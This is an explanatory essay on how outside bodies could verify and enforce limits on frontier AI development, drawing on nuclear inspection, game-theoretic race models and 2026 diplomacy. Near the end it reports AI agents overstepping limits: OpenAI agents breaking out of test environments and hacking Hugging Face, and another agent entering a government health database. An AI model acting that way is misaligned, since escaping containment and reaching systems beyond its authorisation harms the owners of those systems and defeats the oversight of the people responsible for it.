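# Third-Party Verification and Enforcement of AI Rules, and How It Combines with Two-Party Agreements

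## What it means to give a third party the job of checking AI rules

In third-party verification of AI rules, states or companies accept a limit or a duty in how they develop or use AI, and appoint an outside organisation to check that each of them keeps it. Some proposals also let the organisation enforce the rules by penalising violators or blocking violations. Both practices began in other fields. International inspectors have visited nuclear facilities since the 1960s, and American stockbrokers have paid for their own regulator since the 1930s.

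Suppose two rival states are uneasy about how fast AI is advancing. One has two AI companies and the other has one. The states and companies all agree that no company will train a new model with more than a set amount of computing power until its previous model has passed a test of how much it would help someone build a biological weapon. (Training is the stage when a developer runs huge amounts of data through a model to give it its abilities.) Each of the five would keep the rule if it could be sure the other four would too, but none of them can be sure. A company that secretly broke the rule might gain months on its competitors, and from outside, a data centre being used for forbidden training looks much like one running existing models for customers.

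Promises alone are unlikely to sustain such a deal. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit themselves if they cannot trust others to do the same, because a state that holds back alone can lose ground to its rival. They see similar pressure on well-meaning companies, and cite reports that leading developers had fallen short of commitments to invest in safety, rushed product releases and suppressed whistleblowers.

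The two states could send inspectors into each other's data centres under a two-party (or bilateral) agreement, or all five members could found or hire a common body to do the inspecting. Each company would then tell the body which data centres it has and what it runs in them. The body would gather evidence on whether these reports were true and complete, and tell all five members whether each company had stayed within the limit. The company under inspection (the "inspected party" in the literature) would not have to show its competitors how its model works.

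*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, defines verification broadly as the ability of one party to attest to what another has done. For AI, this covers claims about how a developer trained a model, which safety tests it ran and how much computing power it used. The Board adds that the checking should not compromise the developer's security or trade secrets. The brief gives the view of independent scientists, not of the United Nations.

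### The developers, the governments and the chips

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In late 2026, the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, while DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the strongest in China. Any international rule on frontier AI therefore depends most on the US and Chinese governments. The European Union, which has a general law on AI, is the other large regulator. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says the United States, China and the EU all have laws or initiatives under which oversight bodies audit developers. These also require developers to report on their own systems, but the Board does not consider self-reporting a substitute for outside checks.

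Some of the pressure for limits now comes from the industry. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes principles for legislation.

Rules of this kind can be checked, to the extent they can, mostly because developers need computing power, or compute, to train and run AI. They also need data and algorithms, but those are files, which people can copy without leaving much trace. Compute comes from specialised chips, which are physical objects housed in buildings.

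The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons for starting with compute. First, compute is necessary. By the Board's figures, the amount used to train frontier models had roughly doubled every six months for a decade, about a millionfold increase. Second, it is detectable, since a large cluster of chips takes up physical resources that are easier to monitor than data or code. Third, it is quantifiable, in operations per second, memory or the number of connected devices. Fourth, it is excludable, meaning that a supplier can withhold chips, which is not possible with a published algorithm. The Board remarks that this also makes compute contested, because some governments already restrict exports of key hardware. Fifth, it is concentrated. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips at the time of the brief, and few companies could afford to use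 them on a large scale, so a verification system would need the consent of a fairly small number of players.

Baker and colleagues confine their analysis to uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, which is the scale that frontier development requires. In the case of the five, the common body could therefore ignore a university laboratory with a rack of chips. Within that scope, they divide the work into two tasks. The body has to establish that the uses a company has declared were what the company said they were. It also has to establish that there are no undeclared uses, either inside known data centres or at a hidden site, because a company could pass every inspection of its declared sites and still be cheating somewhere else.

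How well a third party could check AI rules today is less certain than some accounts suggest. Martin and Kelly (2026) say in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Baker and colleagues agree that states could eventually become confident in such checks, but warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies involved. Staff interviews and whistleblower protections could start with little preparation. Checks that rely on the chips, or on devices attached to them, will probably remain possible to evade until research advances substantially.

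Measuring compute also has limits, because an inspector can know exactly how many operations went into a model without knowing whether it is dangerous. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers present techniques for examining a model's inner workings inadequate for proving anything about them to another party. Now or fairly soon, a verification body could confirm more external facts: how much compute a developer used and where, what data went into training, and whether the developer followed the safety tests it had agreed to.

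Algorithms are a further difficulty. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that research on algorithms is much harder to monitor than access to chips, and that as algorithms improve, any compute that escapes the rule can do more. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a company at the limit could train a model that would have taken eight times the limit at the start. Even faithful enforcement of the original limit would then offer little protection.

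A rule's effectiveness also depends on who has signed the agreement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that a developer can rent data-centre capacity in a country outside the agreement. A rule that binds two states and three companies can therefore be evaded through a sixth party that never accepted it.

### Restraint alone and restraint together

Carlsmith's essay also draws a distinction that helps place the common body among the alternatives. He joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025), but he says the essay on restraint gives his own views, not his employer's.

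His subject is capability restraint, by which he means the ability to steer or hold back AI development when safety requires it. An earlier essay in the same series, *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), compares the most powerful system a developer has built so far with the most powerful system it could build safely. Safety research raises the limit of what the developer can build safely, and restraint keeps the developer from exceeding that limit.

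Individual capability restraint is restraint that one actor can exercise without anyone else's agreement. Carlsmith describes two forms. In "burning a lead", a developer that is ahead slows down and uses its lead to do safety work. In "dropping out of the race", a developer slows or stops even though it will fall behind, perhaps because it considers the risk of continuing unacceptable whatever others do. A cautious company can do either immediately, and neither creates much pressure to centralise control over AI. But a company with a four-month lead can use at most four months for safety work, and a company that drops out leaves the others racing, so most of the danger remains.

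Collective capability restraint addresses that weakness. Several actors slow down because of some interaction among them, or because of an outside actor such as a regulator. Examples in the 2025 essay include mutual commitments that can be credibly verified and government enforcement of safety practices.

In the 2026 essay, Carlsmith says that the collective forms of restraint "can blur and combine". His first example is several actors cooperating to empower a third party, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, to verify and enforce norms. They might also cooperate to make enforcement easier, for instance by building data centres that are deliberately vulnerable to attack if the cooperation collapses. Different actors can also be under different kinds of restraint at once, as when domestic law slows the companies within a country while some other mechanism deals with the race between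 countries.

So a common body can seldom fully replace a treaty or a statute. In the case of the five, the two states might bind each other by a bilateral agreement and their own companies by law, and the body would then check compliance with both. A mixed arrangement is one like this, in which law, agreements and common bodies each bind different actors.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about the domestic part than the international part, though he calls himself fairly pessimistic about both in absolute terms. Within a country, and plausibly among close allies, he thinks it reasonable to bar developers by law from proceeding unless a neutral third party certifies that they have met clear safety standards. He compares this to what governments already require of nuclear power and commercial flight. There is no government above countries to pass such a law, only partial tools such as treaties, inspection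 agencies and export controls. Carlsmith thinks rivals may find it easier to cooperate than the usual picture of an arms race implies, since each may prefer to hold back as long as the other does, but he worries that international restraint would concentrate power.

### Writing, verifying, judging, enforcing

Carlsmith's phrase "verify and enforce" combines four tasks that the founders of a body would have to assign separately. A body may have any one or several of them.

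Somebody has to write the rule, and it has to be specific enough to check. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "pacing" the frontier has become a popular idea in Washington and San Francisco although nobody knows what it means or how it would work. An inspector cannot check a developer against "go more slowly", so the rule has to name a quantity, such as a number of operations or a score on a particular test. Baker and colleagues stress that even a perfectly verifiable rule can fail to address the danger that prompted it. The body that writes a rule does not have to check compliance with it. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, publishes technical standards and leaves it to other organisations to certify that a firm meets them.

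Verifying means gathering and weighing evidence. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states have not diverted declared nuclear material to weapons. A body verifying AI rules would report findings of fact, for example that a site that declared three thousand chips in use for training had used nine thousand.

A judge decides whether that fact amounts to a violation. The extra six thousand chips may have been serving customers, or the rule may be unclear about experiments that a developer abandons halfway. There may also be no count because the company kept the inspectors out. Baker and colleagues suggest that the judge could presume a refusal conceals a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or that the rule could make refusal itself a violation. The International Court of Justice judges disputes between states that accept its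 jurisdiction, but it cannot enforce its rulings itself.

The body's judgments become harder if it must also decide when development may resume. Carlsmith calls a plain halt "red-lighting" and the approval of further steps "green-lighting". Confirming a halt mostly requires monitoring chips. To approve the next model, an international institution would have to assess its safety, which Carlsmith thinks would be difficult, though perhaps not impossible, without sharing algorithms and other sensitive property among the participating countries.

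Founders are most likely to withhold the job of enforcement. The UN Security Council can order sanctions that every member state must apply, but few other international bodies have comparable power. Voluntary schemes often include no enforcement at all. In autumn 2026 the White House and some leading AI companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) describes it as a voluntary path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that industry self-regulation will need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it.

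With AI, verification and enforcement can be hard to separate, because the same chips can be used for both. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer must notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the compute confirms the notice before granting access. The check also enforces the rule, because a developer that hasn't given notice is denied the chips. This is convenient, but it gives whoever runs the check considerable power over developers. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification tool that doubles as an enforcement tool, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action.

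Founders of existing bodies have divided the work in different ways. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokerage firms fund, does all four jobs under the supervision of a federal agency: it writes rules, examines firms, hears cases and fines or expels members. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects, and its governing board can find a state in breach, but it must turn to the Security Council for sanctions. The five parties in the training case could set up a common body with a narrower role than either. Their treaty would limit it to inspecting and reporting, and each government would be responsible for punishing the companies on its own soil.

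## Why rivals might prefer a common inspector to checking each other

The two states in the training case could manage without a common body by inspecting each other's data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union began to do at each other's missile plants in 1988. Whether a third party would serve them better depends partly on why either might break the deal. A state that is willing to keep the rule, and doubts only whether the other will, needs information about the other's compliance. But if a state would gain by breaking the rule even while the other kept it, it must also be deterred, and an inspector's report will do that only if some penalty follows.

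### A race in numbers

Carlsmith illustrates the choice with a race between two countries. Either could build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at practically all intellectual work, and either could lose control of it, causing human extinction. In the example, one country's government puts the risk of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does and 10% if neither rushes. If humanity survives a race, the winner shapes the world order. If neither country rushes, the resulting order is somewhere between the ones the two governments would choose.

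Those three percentages come from Carlsmith, but he gives no figures for how good each order would be, so the other numbers are assumptions. Suppose extinction scores 0, the rival's order 0.4, a shared order 0.7 and your order 1, and that each country is equally likely to win if both rush. Your payoff is the chance of survival multiplied by the score of the order that follows.

| Your payoff | Rival restrains itself | Rival rushes |
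|---|---|---|
| You restrain yourself | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Joint restraint, for example, scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If both rivals rush, you are equally likely to win, which scores 0.50, or lose, which scores 0.16, so the average is 0.33.

You do best to match the rival, holding back if it holds back and rushing if it rushes. If the rival's payoffs mirror those in this table, game theorists call the situation a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but neither wants to be left waiting for it. Katzke and Futerman (2025) also argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence has this structure, which they call a trust dilemma. The game has two stable outcomes, one where both sides cooperate and one where both race.

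Restraint is the better choice for you only if the rival is more than about 57% likely to hold back too. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 0.63p + 0.16(1 − p) to you and rushing is worth 0.50p + 0.33(1 − p), so restraint is worth more when p exceeds 0.17/0.30.

Verification can raise p. Suppose p starts at 50%, which is too low for you to hold back, and then an inspector who catches half of all violations and never raises a false alarm finds nothing. Among a hundred such rivals, all fifty honest ones would get a clean report, and so would twenty-five of the fifty cheats. A clean report should therefore raise p to 50/75, or about 67%, which is high enough that you do better to hold back. If the rival gets equally good news about you, the deal can survive even though the inspector misses half the cheats and punishes nobody.

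Carlsmith warns that a country that assumes its opponent will defect may cause it to do so, and adds that visible willingness to cooperate makes cooperation more likely.

### When a clean report is not enough

Now suppose you dread the rival's order much more, so it scores only 0.1. The shared order, again halfway between the two, scores 0.55.

| Your payoff | Rival restrains itself | Rival rushes |
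|---|---|---|
| You restrain yourself | 0.495 | 0.04 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.27 |

Rushing is now the better move whatever the rival does. If the rival reasons the same way, both rush and score 0.27, although both could have scored 0.495 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so even an inspector who proved that the rival was complying would not change your best move. With Carlsmith's percentages and a shared order always scored halfway, the stag hunt turns into a prisoner's dilemma when the score for the rival's order falls below about 0.11. Two governments could agree about the risk of extinction and still be in different games, because one minds living under its rival more than the other does.

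In a prisoner's dilemma, a deal needs a penalty as well as information. A state has reason to comply if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating. In the second table, cheating on a compliant rival gains you only 0.005, so with a 50% chance of detection, any penalty above 0.01 would be enough. The rival could impose a penalty by going back to the race, which would reduce your payoff by 0.23, from 0.50 to 0.27. Even a 3% chance of detection would then deter you.

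That low figure depends on the scores, however. If the shared order is worth 0.5 instead of 0.55, the gain from cheating rises to 0.05 and the necessary chance of detection rises to about 22%. The calculation also assumes that the rival finds out early enough to race on equal terms. A cheat caught a week before finishing would lose very little.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, derive a fuller version of the condition for weapons. One state can arm in secret, and another watches from outside and offers concessions in exchange for restraint. A deal is possible if

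δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that the secret programme succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and S is the total benefit of having a deal. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than under punishment, k is the cost of the programme, and δ, which is below one, discounts the future. The left side is the most the cheat could forfeit, weighted by the chance of forfeiting it. Success also exposes the cheat because, in the model, a newly armed state reveals its strength to gain bargaining power. The right side is the expected profit from cheating. So a technology that a state can acquire quickly, or that greatly changes the balance of power, needs closer monitoring.

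The penalty also has to be believable. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, contends that Washington tends to protect the arms-control process by not acting seriously on violations, and keeps honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If rivals expect this, better detection does little to deter them, because they expect almost no penalty if caught. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change their incentives when survival is at stake. The threat of a return to racing is less open to that objection than a fine or a trade sanction, because the loss it threatens is as large as the stakes of the race. However, resuming the race would also harm the state that carries out the threat.

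### Which game the rivals are in

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when it would be in a state's own interest to stop developing superintelligence. In their model, two states each either pause or race, and a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The result depends mainly on how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be, relative to the benefit of winning safely. In one case, the states are equally capable, expect the winner to gain everything, and are fairly certain what it takes to win. By the paper's formulas, both race if they rate the catastrophe at less than about 1.6 times the benefit, and both pause, whatever the other does, if they rate it above about 8.9 times. Between those values they are in a stag hunt, where each does better to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. If the winner's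 advantage is 30% smaller, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8.

Roussel and colleagues also find that when one state is well ahead, it may pause because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. An inspector would then confirm the leader's fear that its rival is racing, and only a penalty or a larger share of the benefits could keep the rival in the deal.

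A similar pattern appears in a model of two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Each firm can change its speed of development at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's technology outruns safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Of the two strategies, racing and pacing, only racing can last if the risk is low, only pacing can last if it is high, and either can last in between. If the firms start level with each other and at the edge of safety, both do better by pacing once the effective rate of disaster exceeds the extra profit growth from racing. But racing can remain stable over a range of risks above that point, so the firms may stay stuck in a race that both would like to leave.

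In the same model, secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, the firm can build a lead before its rival responds, and the longer they stay hidden, the more tempting this becomes. So inspectors who see a firm's internal AI models as well as its released products could help even without the power to punish.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more pessimistic model. In a nuclear standoff, a state that refrains from striking can expect to survive, so the worse a war would be, the stronger the reason to wait. The paper argues that in a race to build AI as capable as humans, one state's waiting does not change the likelihood of global catastrophe, so the size of the disaster does not affect the decision to deploy. Carlsmith's example offers no better outlook for a country that waits alone, since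 the risk is 60% if the rival wins. It is more hopeful only because joint restraint lowers the risk to 10%. The two accounts differ over whether a country can make its own restraint conditional on its rival's, which is difficult without some way to check what the rival is doing.

Some actors fit neither game. Carlsmith points out that someone who thinks the risk is imaginary will rush whatever others do, and would not even prefer everyone slowing down to everyone racing. If all the risks in the first table are set to zero, rushing alone scores 1, while joint restraint and a joint race both score 0.7. A government with those beliefs gains nothing from the deal, and loses if slower development delays the benefits. Inspection would not give it a reason to join. Carlsmith thinks it might still join for other reasons, such as preventing a rival's bid for military supremacy or reducing the danger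 of bioterrorism.

Even a government that believes in the risk may think it can manage without cooperation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that an agreement might be unnecessary if the United States kept its lead through strong export controls on chips and very strong security around its models. Even then, the United States would have only as much time for safety work as its lead provided.

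### Ninety inspections or ten

If ten members want checks and inspect one another, each has nine others to visit, which makes 90 inspecting relationships. A common body needs only ten, one for each member. In general, n members need n(n − 1) relationships to inspect one another and n with a common body, so the difference grows with membership. There is no difference with only two members. The United States and China, for example, would have two inspecting relationships either way.

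Saving money is a weak reason for rivals this rich to prefer a common inspector. Coe and Vaynman leave the monitoring budget out of their model because it is typically negligible beside the cost of arming or fighting. Cost matters more to small members, few of which could staff nine inspectorates with people who understand AI chips. Under mutual inspection, they would probably have to rely on whatever a larger member chose to tell them.

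If Washington announces that Beijing has trained a forbidden model, other governments have to decide whether to believe it, knowing that Washington has reasons to say so whether or not it is true. The same holds if Beijing accuses Washington. *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (Abbott and Snidal, 1998) identifies centralisation and independence as the properties that make such organisations useful. A centralised body has permanent staff and procedures, and can apply the same test to every member. An independent one has some freedom to report what it finds without first asking the member concerned. Findings from a body with both properties are harder to dismiss as a rival's accusations, and may persuade countries outside the dispute to join in a penalty.

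According to Inkstick's *Arms Control in Today's Disinformation Environment*, the authority of common bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons depends on states accepting their processes and findings as legitimate. Russia's efforts to undermine the chemical weapons inspectors' work in Syria have already weakened that acceptance.

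A common body can also help keep rivals from waiting for each other to stop first. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh find that good monitoring can create a reason to delay, because each of two firms would like to confirm that the other has stopped before stopping itself. With separate inspectorates, each side may wait for its own inspectors to report before it acts. A common body could set one date, check both sides that day and release the two results together.

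Despite these advantages, members have to trust an organisation that they cannot fully observe. Political scientists call this a principal–agent problem. The members (the principals) hand a task to the body (their agent) because they cannot do it as well themselves, and for the same reason they find it hard to tell whether its staff are careful, biased or pursuing their own aims. Tighter control reduces that danger but also makes the body look less independent, and so less credible to outsiders. States have handled this trade-off very differently across fields. The nuclear agency conducts routine and special inspections, while most human rights treaty bodies do little more than collect governments' reports on themselves.

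In *Trust but Verify*, Abbott (1993) explains such differences by what he calls the rational design hypothesis, that states tend to shape their agreements to fit the strategic situation they face. Applied to the two tables, this would mean that rivals in a stag hunt could begin with modest inspections that reassure both sides. Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma would need inspections that a determined cheat could seldom evade, and an agreed way of dealing with anyone caught cheating.

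### Revealing enough to verify without revealing enough to harm

The stronger reason for two rivals to consider a third-party inspector is how much each would learn by inspecting the other. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a simple arrangement in which inspectors work on site beside the staff of laboratories and data centres, question them, and have physical access to hardware and research projects. Such a team would be hard to deceive, but it would also learn a great deal that a competitor would like to know.

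Coe and Vaynman argue that this problem, more than cheating itself, explains why arms control is rare. A deal has to give the inspecting state enough access to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned to attack or arm than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more access than this limit allows, no level of access will satisfy both sides, even if both would prefer a deal to an arms race.

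Coe and Vaynman's model implies that if inspection revealed only whether each side was complying, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. Perfect monitoring would leave neither side militarily worse off than it would be with no deal, and both would save the cost of arming. Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off between checking compliance and revealing other information in disputes ranging from the interwar conferences, where rivals could count battleships without going aboard, to the Cold War treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which both sides accepted only after narrowing the inspections.

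They expect the trade-off to be worse when the restricted activity is small, quick or similar to permitted civilian work, because inspectors then have to look more closely. It is also worse when the building also holds other secrets. A ban on producing nuclear material is therefore easier to check than a ban on making that material into a bomb, which a state can do quickly at any of many military bases. Large-scale AI training has some features of each. It takes place in a few large buildings, but the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work, and the building may hold the developer's most valuable algorithms.

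Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, see an added difficulty for inspection where AI overlaps with cyber weapons. Cyber weapons are useful mainly while they remain secret, so an inspection that reveals them can make them less useful, whereas an inspector can count stored explosives without weakening them.

In principle, a third party can avoid the trade-off by having all the access it needs and telling the rival only whether the inspected state has complied. Coe and Vaynman say this requires both states to trust the body to report any cheating it finds and to keep everything else from the other side. They cite the UN inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s as a case where confidentiality failed, because the United States reportedly used the inspections to gather intelligence.

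Suppose, as an invented example, that an inspector must see 80% of what happens at a site to deter cheating, but the inspected state can safely let its rival learn only 40%. The state would have to refuse direct inspection by the rival, but it could accept a common body, even one that leaks, as long as no more than half of what the body sees reaches the rival. In reality, some secrets matter much more than others, and a single leaked file might be too many.

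In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the leaks that Carlsmith worries about could do damage in two ways. They would make inspection less safe for the inspected party, and they would make secret cheating more likely to succeed, so inspections would have to become even more intrusive. If an international body had to approve a new American model, and some of its staff came from China or secretly worked for Beijing, Washington would probably assume that China would get the model's algorithms. Leaked algorithms could then speed up hidden projects running on whatever chips had escaped the inspectors.

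A common body also concentrates the risk of espionage, because a spy inside it may reach the secrets of every member. If the members inspected one another instead, a spy inside one inspectorate could take only what that inspectorate had seen. This is a reason to ask the body only narrow questions, such as how many chips a site contains and whether a run exceeded the limit, and to show it as little as possible about how a model works. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) goes further and proposes mechanisms on the chips themselves to do the third party's job.

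### The preference for one's own inspectors

Great powers may still refuse to rely on anyone else's inspectors. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that International Atomic Energy Agency-style inspections have applied largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted anything as invasive. They find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial exception on inspections, since its inspectors have worked in the United States, Russia and China, but those countries had other weapons to fall back on. Carlsmith doubts that rivals this large could find a neutral third party at all.

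For such rivals, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) raises the possibility of a "new START for AI". The START treaties limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. According to the paper, they required the two countries to monitor each other intensively, with equipment specially made to protect each side's secrets.

A government has reason to prefer its own inspectors because it can choose them, train them and question them when they come home, whereas it has to take a common body's clean report partly on trust and may learn too late of a violation the body missed. But a state that insists on sending its own people abroad will usually have to admit the rival's people in return, and those are the inspectors it has most reason to fear. The United States came to that view in the 1980s, when, as Coe and Vaynman recount, its officials decided they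 could not accept their own proposal for inspections anywhere at any time.

Two rivals could divide the inspections according to what an inspector would see. Each rival's team might count the other's chips and check its power supplies, which would reveal less about algorithms, while a common body inspected the records and code that neither would show the other. The rivals would have to trust that body with less information than if it did all the inspecting, but it would still see the most sensitive information.

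## How a group of states could found the body

Before rivals can use a common body, even for part of the inspecting, a government has to propose it, others have to agree on a text, and enough of them have to accept that text as binding. The main proposals differ over whether a group of allies, all countries together, or the United States and China should go first. All three approaches had supporters in autumn 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes simultaneous efforts by groups of like-minded countries, by the United States and China, which have made a limited deal about AI incidents, and by the United Nations, whose processes are open to every member but still new.

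### From a proposal to the first inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency took less than four years to set up. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953. Eight countries on the Western side began drafting its statute, and the Soviet Union and three others joined them later. A conference of 81 countries approved the text in October 1956, and the agency started work in 1957. But it had little to inspect at first. Most states accepted inspection of all their nuclear material only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970.

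Founders must decide how many ratifications will bring their treaty into force. The agency's statute required 18, including at least three from a list of five leading nuclear countries. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 set a much higher bar by requiring all 44 countries on a list to ratify. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, so the treaty has never taken effect.

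Such a condition is risky. If each of 44 countries independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify is about 10% (0.95^44). If only two countries had to ratify, it would be about 90%. An AI agreement could hardly require fewer than two, the United States and China, because without them it would leave most frontier developers unchecked.

Some of the work can begin before ratification is complete. The test-ban treaty's preparatory commission built a worldwide network of sensors although the treaty is still not in force, and the network has detected every nuclear test North Korea has announced. A similar commission for AI could train inspectors and agree on how to count chips while legislatures were still debating ratification.

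The type of agreement also affects how long the process takes. Governments can issue a political statement within days, but it is not legally binding. In a framework convention, they accept general duties and leave specific limits to later protocols. They did this to protect the ozone layer, agreeing a convention in 1985 and a protocol limiting chemicals in 1987. A treaty that sets limits and inspections from the start usually takes longest, and in the United States it needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present.

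Membership has to be worth more than staying out. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty are promised help with civilian nuclear technology, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not trade certain chemicals with countries outside it. The obvious equivalent for AI is access to advanced chips and rented computing power, which members would get and outsiders would lose. But chips are an awkward reward, since each shipment adds to the hardware that inspectors must track.

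### Allies first

Dario Amodei described one version of the allied route, the "entente", in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to a growing number of countries in return for their support. He hoped that even the adversaries would eventually do better to take the offer than to hold out. The entente is a strategy for winning and includes no inspectorate, but a coalition like this could found one and would have plenty to offer its members.

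Two proposals from summer 2026 would also put the United States in charge. One, raised at the G7's June meeting, was for a coalition. The other, from OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman in July, was for a forum that would certify countries.

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Trager, Harack and colleagues, describes how countries could be certified. An international organisation would judge whether each government oversees its own AI developers to an agreed standard. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. International civil aviation already works partly this way, with a UN agency auditing how governments oversee their airlines. The international staff would need to see fewer of a company's secrets, because the national regulator would inspect the company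 closely. But they would depend on that regulator's honesty, which rival countries are unlikely to trust.

Allies can probably agree sooner than rivals because they already share intelligence and have less reason to fear one another's inspectors. But they also have less need of inspection. If the state with two companies in the training case founded a body with its allies, the body would check both of those companies but not the rival's, which is the one causing concern. Excluding the rival could even make matters worse if it is far behind and races anyway, as in Roussel and colleagues' model.

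Countries outside the alliance may object to being shut out. Pakistan supported calls to pace frontier AI at the UN General Assembly, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", as Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*. A coalition that reserves chips for its members is close to what Pakistan fears. The coalition could respond by publishing its membership conditions and admitting any country that meets them, but then it would have to be willing to admit China.

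### Every country from the start

The United Nations has two new AI bodies that are open to all its members. Secretary-General António Guterres says the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a voice and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives them all the same evidence. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November he urged governments to use both bodies to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He also urged them to work towards a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight". Neither body has inspectors, so that oversight would need a new institution or a new mandate for an existing one.

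Several governments have called for new international agreements or bodies on AI. President Erdoğan of Türkiye told the General Assembly that a UN convention on AI was long overdue. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country would miss out on AI's basic benefits, according to Jahangir and Hendrix. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, and his government offered Shanghai as its seat. Chinese officials have presented it chiefly as a way to share AI more widely and coordinate rules, which falls far short of admitting foreign inspectors to Chinese data centres.

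A universal body would not be accused of gatekeeping, and it would leave fewer countries where a developer could rent computing power that the rules do not cover. But getting every country to agree would be difficult, as a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026 showed.

France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting. The Center on International Cooperation says it was the Council's first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. In July, a group of OpenAI agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that another OpenAI agent had got into a government health database. France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would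 bring it within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that the chief executives of three AI companies gave briefings, as did Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. He also called for governments to license frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) says that Altman favoured common standards for measuring what models can do. Amodei's proposals would include more countries than his entente. He suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons,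 and evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models.

The governments disagreed more than their guests did. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI must not drift towards global governance, and that rapid progress was no reason to pause. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for cooperation that gives equal weight to development and security. Russia's deputy representative agreed that humans must keep control of AI, but said each state should decide on its own controls. He added that any dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, includes the Chinese and Russian remarks and Kratsios's remark on pausing.

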